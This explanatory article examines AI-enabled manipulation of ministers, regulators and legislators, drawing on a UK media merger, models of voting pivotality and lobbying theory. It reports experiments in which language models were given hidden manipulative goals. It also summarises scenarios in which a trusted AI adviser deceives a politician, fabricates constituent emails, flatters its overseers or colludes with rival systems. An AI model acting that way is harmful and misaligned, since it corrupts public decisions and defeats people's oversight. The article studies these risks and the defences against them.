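# Targeted AI manipulation of policymakers, executives and other key decision-makers

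## What manipulating a decision-maker means, and the ways AI can reach one

Targeted AI manipulation of decision-makers is the use of AI to change, by unfair means, what a particular person in authority decides. A decision-maker is someone whose own choice can change a law, a budget, an appointment, a deal or a military action. Much of the public debate about AI and persuasion concerns voters and consumers, but regulators have begun to name this narrower risk. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary European rulebook for companies that build general-purpose AI models, includes both "large populations" and "high-stakes decision-makers" among the targets of harmful manipulation.

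### One decision and its entry points

In November 2025 the Daily Mail's owner, DMGT, announced that it wanted to buy the company behind the Daily Telegraph, another British newspaper. The Enterprise Act 2002 allows a minister to intervene in a media merger on public-interest grounds, and the culture secretary did so on 12 February 2026. In her statement, she cited the need for enough different views in the news media and enough different people in control of media companies (UK Parliament, 2026). She called her role "quasi-judicial", which means roughly that she had to decide as a judge would, on the evidence and the legal tests.

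The decision was the Culture Secretary's, but many of the documents had to go through other people first. She had already told DMGT what she was inclined to do and considered the company's written reply, according to a letter from her department, DCMS (2026). She then asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to report to her by 10 June. Both invited outside comments on 13 February, the CMA through its *Daily Mail and General Trust plc / Telegraph Media Group merger inquiry* (2026) and Ofcom through its *Public interest test on the potential merger situation* (2023), a page it kept updating during the case.

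| Point in the decision | Who handles it | What AI could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments | Case officers at the regulators | Write many submissions that look independent, or summarise the genuine ones with a slant |
| Regulators' reports | Analysts and their managers | Supply a false market figure through a research chatbot |
| The bidder's letters | Departmental lawyers, then the minister | Fit the argument to what the minister has said before |
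| Internal advice | Civil servants and political advisers | Condense a long file and drop an awkward objection |
| Calls and messages | The private office, sometimes the minister | Imitate a colleague or a regulator |
| Press and social media | The press office | Create an appearance of public feeling |
| The minister's own questions | The minister, with a chatbot | Answer in a way that favours one outcome |

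None of this is an allegation about the Telegraph bid, and some of these uses can be proper, such as a company using software to write a better letter. According to a further statement from UK Parliament, the minister later allowed the holder of an option to buy the Telegraph group to sell it to Axel Springer, a German media company, and said she was not minded to intervene in that merger either. The new buyer meant a new assessment, with most of the same entry points.

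### What goes into a chatbot's answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The user's question is only part of the model's input. The company or office that runs the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, which the AI Office defines as the instructions, guidelines and context that a model receives before a user's conversation begins. Users seldom see this prompt. Many chatbots also search the web or an organisation's files, retrieve passages that match the question, and add them to the input for the model to use in its answer.

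When an official asks such a chatbot about newspaper ownership, the answer therefore depends on the model's training, the system prompt and the documents the search turned up. Anyone who can alter one of these can change the answer without meeting the official or the minister.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, the broadest of the three terms, means changing a belief or a choice through communication, honest or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the target can examine. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) drew the same line between AI that relies on evidence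 and sound reasoning and AI that exploits biases or misrepresents information. Coercion falls outside the scheme because it takes options away, whereas manipulation leaves them in place and distorts the choice between them.

A bidder who sends the minister a signed letter with circulation figures for officials to check is clearly using honest persuasion. Suppose the bidder also encloses a moving and truthful account by a reporter who fears for his job. The account may sway the minister without adding to the evidence on plurality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026) discusses a similar problem: graphic pictures of the harm from smoking may teach the viewer nothing new, yet they are not obviously manipulative.

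Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. An email sent in the name of a regulator's chief executive that cites an invented market share is a clear example. A briefing that uses only true sentences but selects facts that lead the reader to a false conclusion is harder to classify. People who equate deception with lying would excuse it, but it fits the definition here if the writer intended the false conclusion.

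Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by exploiting weaknesses in how they judge. One tactic is to make a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. By almost any definition, an adviser manipulates a new minister if he tells her week after week that she does not understand media economics, so that she stops checking what he gives her.

Framing is more disputed, and philosophers have not settled which kinds count as manipulative. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon cites a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, and an official could present a merger remedy to a minister in the same way. Defenders of such framing point out that the surgeon has to state the number one way or the other. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a passenger on a crowded subway train, who cannot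 avoid bumping into people but has no excuse for deliberately shoving a rival out of the door.

### Why intent, concealment and interests all matter

No single theory covers everything that people call manipulation. A definition based on trickery covers Iago, who feeds Othello false suspicions, but misses the colleague who simply nags, while one based on pressure short of coercion does the reverse. The definition above joins the two with an "or", much as the philosopher Joel Rudinow did in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a definition of this form leaves open what the two halves have in common, but it is probably adequate for an office that only wants to recognise an attempt.

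Concealment matters because people correct for influence that they can see. A minister who reads a letter from DMGT knows what DMGT wants and can discount it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, but this is not quite right, since guilt trips and peer pressure often work openly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) presents covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

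One experiment gives some support for taking concealment seriously. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Participants whose screens named the model's tactics and hidden incentives shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than the others did. The screens also explained how the tactics work, so the result does not isolate the effect of revealing the aim. The researchers also knew the hidden aim because they had built the agent, whereas a minister's office would have to discover it.

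Manipulation requires some intent. An official who misremembers a figure misleads the minister but does not manipulate her. It is less clear how much intent is needed. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want to get one's way and be reckless about the means, and that the manipulator need not be aware of this.

AI makes the question harder, because a program may have nothing like a human intention. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines dishonesty in an AI model as making statements that contradict its own internal beliefs, with the explicit or implicit intent that a human accept them. By that test, a chatbot that invents a legal precedent by mistake is not dishonest, although a minister who believes it is just as misled. Carroll and colleagues require only that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour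 affects some objective, which an observer could in principle establish. Others count a system as manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation.

Some manipulation seems justified because it serves the target's interests. A friend who uses a guilt trip to keep someone from returning to an abusive partner helps her, even if an honest talk would have been better. Anne Barnhill therefore defines manipulation as influence that makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in their self-interest.

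A test based on the target's self-interest needs amending for public officials, because they decide on behalf of others. A lobbyist could flatter a minister into a ruling that helps her career but leaves the country with fewer independent newspapers, and by that test she would have lost nothing. The test should instead use the public interest she holds office to serve, which the statute sets out for media mergers.

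Akbulut and colleagues draw a distinction that is useful for official decisions. Manipulation causes process harm when it damages a person's ability to deliberate, and outcome harm only when it leads her to change her belief or behaviour to her detriment. They read the EU's AI Act as banning manipulative techniques only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That test is narrow for a quasi-judicial ruling, because the public has a stake in how the minister reached her decision, even if she would have made the same one without being manipulated.

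### Four roles for AI

In the most familiar arrangement, a human persuader such as a lobbyist, campaigner or intelligence officer uses AI to research a target, draft messages and keep up a correspondence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than both experts and lay people, and concludes that campaigns could use it to replace their professional persuaders. AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers in each conversation. The accuracy of that information varied widely between models, so a small ministerial team would have more claims to check than it could manage.

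AI can also impersonate people. A cloned voice or other deepfake (AI-generated audio, image or video that imitates a real person) deceives the target about who is speaking, while the request itself may sound routine. Officials and company staff have already encountered such fakes.

Leaders and their staffs consult chatbots, and whoever writes the system prompt, trains the model or plants text in its sources can try to steer the answers they read. Akbulut and colleagues tested a version of this with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They gave the model a covert goal in its system prompt. When they also instructed it to use specific manipulative cues, such cues appeared in 30.3% of replies. When they instead instructed it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation, the cues still appeared in 8.8% of replies. The frequency of cues did not consistently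 predict how much people changed their minds, so counting them gives only a rough idea of the danger.

The remaining possibility is that a system pursues aims nobody chose. Carroll and colleagues describe how training could produce such aims. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and developers often reward systems for approval, clicks or viewing time, which manipulation can increase. A video service might learn to draw people into a long series because they hate to abandon what they have started. Similarly, an assistant that learns from officials' ratings might learn to tell them what they like to hear. Carroll and colleagues based their argument on how training works, and in 2023 they claimed only that this outcome cannot be ruled out. The 8.8% figure does not show whether systems develop such aims, because the researchers had supplied the goal.

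The roles can overlap in one operation, but distinguishing them helps because they call for different defences. For example, calling back on a known number will expose an impostor but does not protect against a briefing tool with slanted instructions.

### The targets and their gatekeepers

The possible targets hold different kinds of power. Legislators vote on bills, ministers approve mergers and appointments, and regulators grant licences and open investigations. Judges rule on disputes, executives and board members commit companies to deals, and commanders order or withhold force. Nearly all of them have aides, officials or assistants who control what reaches them.

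An earlier British media takeover bid shows how lobbying can focus on a gatekeeper. In 2010 and 2011 News Corp, Rupert Murdoch's company, was seeking full ownership of the broadcaster BSkyB, and the decision fell to Jeremy Hunt, then culture secretary. The Leveson Inquiry, a judge-led investigation of the British press, later obtained 161 pages of emails about the company's lobbying. The emails appeared to show private contact between Hunt and the lobbyist Frédéric Michel, but Michel testified that the overwhelming majority of the contact was with other people in the department, mainly Adam Smith, Hunt's special adviser.

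The inquiry's counsel counted 191 telephone calls, 158 emails and 799 text messages between Michel and the department, according to The Independent's *How the 'Minister for Murdoch' made case for BSkyB deal*. Smith alone texted Michel 257 times in a little over seven months.

In his *Oral statement to Parliament*, Hunt denied that News Corp had influenced his decisions through a back channel. He conceded that the volume and tone of the messages were "clearly not appropriate in a quasi-judicial process", and Smith resigned. The department's most senior civil servant told the inquiry that Smith had fallen into a "web of manipulation and exaggeration" (Cooper, 2012, *Senior civil servant criticises Smith NewsCorp relationship*). Lord Justice Leveson found a "serious hidden problem" in the channel between the two men, according to The Independent's *Cameron and Hunt let off lightly with conflict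 of interest warning*. The case shows that a lobbyist could keep up a long private exchange with someone who worked closely with a minister, even though the minister's own dealings had to be formal. It doesn't prove that the contact changed Hunt's mind.

An aide is easier to reach than a minister, and contacting an aide looks like ordinary business. The aide also decides what goes into the minister's folder. The aide's summary may repeat a company's claim without naming the company, and a minister who trusts the aide then has no reason to discount it.

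Manipulation can sometimes work even when the decision-maker doesn't believe the claim. Rudinow imagined a man who fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer to get into a psychiatric ward. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to comply. Procedure may likewise leave a minister little room to set aside an official report she doubts.

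Michel's campaign took one lobbyist many months of calls and messages. AI could provide that kind of attention with much less effort, and to a dozen junior officials at once. AI may also take over some of the gatekeeping. Software that sorts a minister's correspondence and summarises her briefing papers does part of Smith's job, and an outsider who can influence the summary doesn't need to befriend the aide.

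## When one decision-maker matters more than many voters

Someone with a limited budget for influencing a government can spend it on a minister and her aides or on voters. The argument for targeting the minister is that her decision takes effect directly, whereas a voter's choice counts only together with millions of others. Rough numbers support this argument for some decisions, but they also show that it depends heavily on whether the manipulator can reach her.

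### The leverage formula

The expected gain to a manipulator from approaching one person is roughly:

gain = (reach × shift × pivotality × stakes) − cost − expected loss from exposure

Reach is the probability that the attempt gets to the target. Shift is how much it then changes the probability that she makes the desired choice. Pivotality is the probability that her choice changes the collective outcome, and stakes are what that outcome is worth to the manipulator. The expected loss from exposure is the probability of discovery multiplied by the damage discovery would do.

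Suppose approval of a merger is worth £50 million to a bidder, the minister alone decides, and a covert approach has a one in five chance of reaching her. If reaching her would raise the probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.10 × 1 × £50 million, or £1 million, where the 1 reflects her sole control of the decision. The attempt is profitable only if its cost and the expected penalties total less than £1 million.

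Because the terms in brackets multiply, one very low value makes the whole product small. A president has great power over outcomes, but a stranger's email will almost certainly never reach one. AI could plausibly raise the reach and the shift, and lower the cost. It does not directly change pivotality, which depends on the institution's rules and how everyone else votes.

### Committees and chambers

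Take a body with an odd number of members, 2m + 1, that decides by simple majority. One member's vote changes the result only when the other 2m members split evenly. If each of them votes yes independently with probability q, the probability of an even split is:

pivotality = C(2m, m) × q^m × (1 − q)^m

Here C(2m, m) is the number of ways to pick which m of the 2m other members vote yes. A proposal passes if those members supply a majority, or if they tie and the remaining member votes yes. Persuading her matters only if the others tie, so the proposal's chance of passing changes by the shift in her probability of voting yes multiplied by the pivotality, which is the probability of a tie.

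In a committee of nine, the other eight members can vote in 256 ways, and 70 of these are ties. With q at 0.5, each member's pivotality is 70/256, or about 0.27, compared with about 0.08 in a chamber of 101. For evenly divided bodies of any size, pivotality is close to 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of other members, so a chamber four times as large gives each member about half the pivotality.

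| Members | Pivotality of one member | Change in outcome if one member moves from 0.5 to 0.6 | Change in outcome if every member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.23 |
| 101 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.48 |

The last column reverses the order. A large chamber protects well against the manipulation of one member, but very little against a source that influences all of them slightly. If most members' offices used the same slanted briefing tool, a ten-point rise in each member's probability of voting for a proposal would take it from an even chance of passing to near certainty.

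The chance that one member's vote decides the outcome also depends on the assumption that the others are evenly divided. If each of them instead has a 0.6 chance of voting yes, that chance falls only a little in the committee of nine, to 0.23. In the chamber of 101 it falls to about 0.01, because a tie among the other 100 becomes very unlikely. A manipulator therefore gains most from swaying an individual legislator when the vote is close, which is also when journalists and opponents watch most carefully.

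Legislators seldom vote independently, since parties tell them how to vote. Suppose the leader of an eleven-member party in the chamber of 101 controls all eleven votes, while the other 90 members each independently have a 0.5 probability of supporting a bill. The party's votes then decide the outcome about 75% of the time. Raising the leader's probability of support from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore raises the bill's chance of passing by about 0.075, compared with 0.1 for a sole decider. A leader whose party holds a majority and votes as a bloc is effectively a sole decider, and the members who follow her have almost no chance of casting a deciding vote.

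### The comparison with an election campaign

If a campaign contacts 100,000 voters in an electorate of 10 million and changes the minds of 3 in every 100, it shifts 3,000 votes. If everyone votes and all 3,000 switch from one side to the other, the margin changes by 6,000 votes, or 0.06 percentage points. That would reverse a defeat by 49.98% to 50.02%, but not one by 49.9% to 50.1%.

Elections are that close more often in some countries than in others. If every margin between a ten-point defeat and a ten-point victory is equally likely, the campaign raises its side's chance of winning by 0.06/20, or 0.003. The corresponding figure for the sole decider, 0.10, is about 33 times as large.

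The binomial formula would give a very different and misleading answer here. If ten million voters each tossed a coin, the margin would usually be only a few thousand votes, and a campaign that switched 3,000 votes would win about 97% of the time. Real voters swing together in response to prices, wars and scandals, so margins are usually much wider. The figures for the chamber of 101 need the same caution because its members also respond to common pressures.

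The ratio of 33 to 1 can also overstate the advantage of targeting the minister, because it assumes that the manipulator is certain to reach her. If the chance of reaching her is only 0.05, the expected effect on her ruling drops to 0.005, not much more than the campaign's 0.003. An election also decides who will make thousands of rulings. Anyone who values control of the government at over 33 times the single ruling would therefore gain more from the campaign, even if access to the minister were certain.

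Mass campaigns might also grow. If one contacted all 10 million voters and still switched 3 in 100, it would change the margin by six points and, on the same assumption about margins, change the chance of victory by 0.30. AI makes it cheap to write a personal message to every voter, but it can't ensure that they read it.

A company that wants one licence will usually gain more by manipulating the person who grants it than by manipulating voters. A foreign power that wants a friendlier government for five years might reasonably target voters instead, or target both.

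### Who has made the case for leaders as targets

Much of the writing on AI persuasion is about society as a whole. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI to improve such tools slowly and defences to improve too. He predicted "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that society would become somewhat worse at working out what is true. Leaders might suffer from this too, but that doesn't show that targeting them is more dangerous than targeting the public.

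A more direct argument appears in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, an early 2026 essay on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. It singles out government as a sector where persuasion would be "particularly worrying". It mainly argues that "the AI only needs to succeed occasionally on specific decisions", while the people it advises may have to be vigilant all the time.

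The essay imagines an AI that wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is undermining him. The AI has earned his trust. He once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, he hears the accusation from the AI, then finds support for it in a think-tank report and a remark by his chief of staff. Emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, press him to act on the issue the adviser told him to ignore. When he asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find.

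In the formula, an AI already working in the politician's office has a reach close to 1, its record of good advice increases the shift, and the pivotality comes from the politician. But the essay assumes systems that outperform people at every remote work task, and it deliberately considers a pessimistic case in which alignment is hard and nobody has put safeguards in place. It does not show that current systems could carry out such a plan.

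A reader commented on the essay that human technical advisers are often biased too, and that democracies have survived this even though some advisers exaggerate threats in their own field and politicians trust them too much or too little. The author replied that human advisers have found it hard to influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still did nearly all the important thinking about whether to believe them. A strong AI might be both executive assistant and trusted adviser, and might also summarise the documents the politician would use to check its advice.

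The reader agreed that leaders might be tempted to defer to very capable systems on every question of strategy, but objected to calling this persuasion. The objection seems right, and it affects what to guard against. An office that looks only for flattery and emotional appeals would miss a plain, well-written briefing that the minister accepts because the previous twenty were correct.

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional month-by-month forecast of rapid AI progress, gives another example. In its July 2027, rival companies push for immediate regulation to slow the leading developer, OpenBrain. They fail because OpenBrain has "enough buy-in from the President", even though only 25% of the public approve of the company and 60% disapprove.

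Such support need not involve manipulation, and a scenario is not evidence that events would go this way. In the same scenario, OpenBrain's managers gradually give more weight to advice from its AI, Agent-3, as it builds up a good record on short-term decisions. Agent-3 tends to say what people want to hear, which makes it less useful for decisions whose results are hard to evaluate. Its short-term record is also least informative about those decisions.

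### Vetoes and rival advisers

Few leaders can decide everything alone. Suppose a policy needs four approvals, each independently 80% likely, which gives it a 41% chance overall. Complete control of one approver lets a manipulator raise that chance only to 51%, but a manipulator who wants to stop the policy can use the same control to reduce it to zero.

Veto points therefore protect much better against someone who wants a new law than against someone who wants to prevent one. OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, is an example of the latter because it only needs regulation not to happen.

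Rival advisers reduce the shift. If an independent official would catch a false claim six times in ten, and the minister then disregarded the claim, a shift of 0.10 would fall to 0.04. A second, equally reliable official working separately would reduce it to 0.016. If both officials rely on the same chatbot or planted report, the second check adds very little. The imagined attack on the longtime adviser is more serious, because it would remove the person most likely to notice later falsehoods.

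Competing AI systems might also expose each other. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* treats this as a possible reason for hope, but notes that the systems might collude and that there may be no mechanism for one to flag another's work. Even if one produced evidence of a lie, the politician might ignore it or switch her trust to the accuser. These problems are reasons to arrange the comparison between systems in advance. A second system could still help, especially if a different company built it and it worked from different documents.

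### Reversal and exposure

The stakes depend on how long a decision lasts. If a rule would earn a manipulator £10 million a year for ten years, but the decision-maker's successor withdraws it after one, the manipulator gets £10 million rather than £100 million. Subsidies, guidance and many regulations can be reversed in this way, but a military strike cannot, and a company may find it very hard to unwind a completed merger.

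Some small decisions cannot be reversed once the occasion has passed. A comment under the same essay mentions a British police force that banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing evidence that an AI system had made up, including an earlier visit to Britain by the team. The local police chief later stepped down. The comment does not suggest that anyone meant to deceive the police, but the episode shows that false material can enter an official decision without skilled persuasion and may be discovered only after it has had its effect.

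Exposure matters more to an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of changing a decision and, independently, a 5% chance of being discovered. Twenty attempts would change two decisions on average, but the attacker would have about a 64% chance of being exposed at least once. Targets might therefore need to catch an AI only occasionally, provided that they then investigate the earlier cases, which the claim that the AI need succeed only now and then leaves out.

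The penalty for being caught varies widely between attackers. A software company that slants its advice to ministers could lose its government contracts, and a domestic lobbyist could lose access to the department, while an anonymous operator abroad may lose only an account.

### Whether doubts about mass persuasion apply to small groups

Sceptics have good evidence that predictions about AI and elections went too far. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They attribute this partly to how people consume information and decide whom to trust. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded human experts came later, but a more persuasive AI still has to get voters' attention.

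Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* lists several reasons for doubt, but they concern electorates and apply unevenly to ministers, regulators and executives.

Political views are hard to change. Suppose an argument raises an undecided person's probability of saying yes from 0.5 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the same argument multiplies the odds equally for someone who starts at 0.02, it raises her probability only to about 0.03. A minister who has campaigned against a policy for years may well start that low, and changing her mind would also hurt her politically. But officials make many decisions on which they have no settled view, such as the remedy in a technical merger case, and a manipulator can target those.

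Simon also gives scarce attention as a reason. It probably protects a minister from strangers better than it protects voters, since her staff discard most of what she is sent, but it protects her much less from an AI adviser whose help she has requested. Simon also points out that participants in persuasion experiments were paid to talk to the models, and that people might not engage the same way outside a study. Case officers at a regulator, though, are paid to read submissions, so in this respect their work resembles the experiments more than ordinary political life does.

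He adds that people find reasons to discount information they disagree with and limit their exposure to it, as they already do with politicians and news outlets they distrust. Leaders presumably do the same when they can see who is speaking. The President in *AI 2027* is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he begins to suspect the AIs of something similar. This general suspicion gives him some protection, but he can't use it to identify which sentence in a briefing is false.

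The 2024 elections provide little evidence about the manipulation of small groups. Researchers can compare a public election result with polls, previous votes and campaign spending, but a minister deliberating in private makes a single decision, often with no record of how she would otherwise have decided. The absence of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for cabinets than for electorates, although it is not evidence that manipulation has taken place.

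### Leaders who still need the public

Leaders often need voters' support, which limits what anyone can gain by persuading the leader alone. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models a ruling elite that prefers one of two policies and can adopt it only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to change public opinion, but larger changes cost disproportionately more. In the final period of the model, the elite pays only if the shortfall in support is small enough that the policy is worth the expense.

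A manipulator who won over such an elite would still fail if the public were too strongly opposed. Cheaper mass persuasion would widen the range of policies the elite could push through. If the cost of persuasion rose with the square of the change in public support, for example, cutting that cost by three quarters would double the gap in support the elite was willing to close. Persuading leaders and persuading the public would then reinforce each other, because there is more to gain from manipulating the people who run a government when that government is better at moving public opinion.

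Kunievsky also finds that a single elite, uncertain which policy it will want next, tends to push opinion towards an even split, because it then takes little persuasion to change which side has the majority. When two opposed elites alternate in power, each may instead prefer a more united public that its rival would find hard to win back. An evenly divided public would also make the 3,000-vote campaign more dangerous, because the campaign could change the result of more elections.

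The model assumes, without testing it, that influencing a small group is much easier than influencing society as a whole. Its small group is also a fraction of the public rather than a cabinet with advisers and gatekeepers. Some important decisions do not need majority support. A media merger, a senior appointment or an order to a military unit may require only one person's approval, and public opinion then restrains that person mainly through her fear of the consequences.

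## How lobbying changes what legislators do

Lobbyists have long tried to change the decisions of a few officials, mostly legally and often under a duty to register. Political scientists have three main explanations for their influence: lobbyists may trade money for votes or access, persuade legislators with information, or do part of the work for legislators who already agree with them. AI would help a lobbyist differently in each case.

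### Money and acquaintance

In the exchange account, a group donates to a legislator's campaign, and in return she votes its way or gives its lobbyist a hearing. Neither side can sue if the other breaks the bargain, so theorists must explain why either would keep it. Some point to long relationships in which each side has a reputation to protect.

The evidence that contributions buy votes is mixed. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, discuss Thomas Stratmann's work on American farm bills, which found an effect. But farm groups had raised their contributions by only $180 during the 1985 debate and $130 during the 1990 one, which would be a very low price for a vote. Groups also give most to legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if they are trying to buy votes.

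The evidence on access is better. A legislator may meet her donors only because they share her views, so comparing donors with other people can't show whether donating increases access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that avoided this problem. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American organisation, asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives to meet about a dozen of its local members and discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All the legislators belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

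Everyone due to attend had given to political campaigns. The organisation described the visitors as "local campaign donors" in emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" in emails to the other 127. The emails were otherwise the same.

| Who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
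| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The second row compares small numbers, eight offices out of 64 against three out of 127, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The gap for members of Congress themselves is less certain, since chance would produce one that large about 7% of the time. The donor label made little difference to whether a group got a meeting at all, but it helped the group meet someone senior.

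The experiment provides very little evidence about votes. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. The offices may also have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The emails gave no names or contribution records, so the offices were responding to a claim they had not checked. The claim was true, but a dishonest sender could have made the same one.

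Personal connections are valuable too. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in about 24% less revenue after the senator left office. Their knowledge of policy presumably didn't change when the senator left, so clients had probably been paying for access.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) found that when a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to switch to the new committee's issues. Lobbyists selling only expertise would have stayed with their old subject. The researchers also found that lobbyists earned some extra pay for expertise, but considerably more for connections.

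### Advice from a biased expert

The persuasion account starts from the fact that lobbyists often know things that legislators don't, such as what a rule would cost a factory or how voters in a district feel about it. Legislators want this information but know lobbyists have a reason to slant it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a biased expert can credibly say.

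Suppose a legislator must set a subsidy for an industry at some level between 0 and 1. The right level, called the state, depends on costs that only the industry's lobbyist knows, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The legislator wants to match the state, while the lobbyist wants a subsidy that is higher by a fixed bias, b. If a is the subsidy and s the state, their losses are:

legislator's loss = (a − s)²

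lobbyist's loss = (a − s − b)²

If the legislator believed any exact figure she heard, the lobbyist would add b to the truth, so exact figures are not credible. Vaguer messages can be. Suppose the lobbyist says only whether the state is low, middling or high, and the legislator picks the midpoint of the range she hears. The lobbyist has no reason to lie if, whenever the state falls exactly on a cut-off between two ranges, he likes the two midpoints equally. His preferred subsidy must then lie halfway between them:

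cut-off + b = (midpoint of the range below + midpoint of the range above) / 2

Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it. With a bias b of 0.05, the difference is 0.2, so three ranges have lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so x is about 0.13 and the cut-offs are near 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges would need 4x + 1.2 = 1, which would make x negative, so the lobbyist can credibly use at most three messages.

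*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general condition that j messages are possible only if the bias is below 1/(2j(j − 1)). For two messages the limit is 1/4, so at a bias of 0.25 nothing the lobbyist says is informative. The last column of the table below gives the legislator's average squared error.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Legislator's expected loss |
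|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None needed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 0.083 |

The lowest range is the shortest, so the lobbyist is most precise when he admits that the industry needs very little. He gains nothing on average from his bias, because the legislator knows about it and allows for it. The bias also leaves both of them worse off, because it limits how much he can tell the legislator. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the same maximum number of messages as a benchmark for language models that advise someone whose preferences differ from theirs. A model that conveys substantially more than this maximum is being more open than self-interest would allow.

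The result depends on strong assumptions. The legislator knows the size and direction of the lobbyist's bias and reasons perfectly about it. She hears from one lobbyist, on one question, and cannot check what he says. He faces no penalty for lying, and neither can commit in advance to a rule for what to say or how to respond.

For AI, the assumption about the bias matters most. Suppose a lobbyist with a bias of 0.25 passes for a neutral expert and the legislator believes his figures. He can then add 0.25 to the true state and get exactly the subsidy he wants whenever that state is 0.75 or lower. The legislator would still be closer to the right level on average than if she had heard nothing, with an expected loss of 0.052 rather than 0.083, but her errors would all favour the industry. Cheaper writing would not help an openly biased lobbyist in this model, because messages already cost him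 nothing.

Changing the other assumptions often helps the legislator. If she can verify documents, the lobbyist can withhold facts but not invent them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* considers an intermediate case in which the lobbyist can lie but has reasons not to, such as audits or the effort of faking evidence. AI could reduce that effort, which would make a convincing technical report weaker evidence that someone had done the work.

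A second lobbyist can also encourage honesty. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a receiver who responds to conflicting reports with an action that both senders dislike, so each prefers to tell the truth. Such an action may not exist in practice. Having more than one option to discuss can also make honesty easier. In another of the paper's examples, a seller who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which product the buyer picks can credibly say which of two products is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a lobbyist who wants funding for either of two projects could credibly say which deserves it more.

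Even errors in transmitting a lobbyist's message can help the legislator slightly. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) models a message that has a small, known probability of being garbled. The legislator then reacts less strongly to a low report, which brings her response closer to what the lobbyist wants and makes him more willing to send one. When the lobbyist's bias is 0.1, an error rate of 1 in 126 cuts her expected loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The result requires that errors be random and that the legislator know how often they occur, so it doesn't justify unreliable AI summaries.

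### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, even though persuasion should be most useful on undecided legislators. Some theorists argue that lobbyists do this to protect allies from the other side's arguments. That would explain attention to wavering allies, but lobbyists also concentrate on their firmest supporters, who are unlikely to change sides.

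Hall and Deardorff explain lobbying's influence as a legislative subsidy, in which lobbyists give free information, drafting and labour to legislators who share their group's aim. Legislators care about many issues but have too few staff hours to work on them all, and they get little done on an issue without that work. A lobbyist specialises in one or two issues and can supply policy analysis, a draft amendment or a speech, as well as political intelligence, such as how many colleagues would support a bill.

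Suppose a legislator's office has 100 staff hours and spends 20 on air quality and 80 on everything else. A lobbyist gives her a speech that saves 10 hours. If she divides the saved hours in the same proportion, air quality gains only 2 hours and her other causes gain 8.

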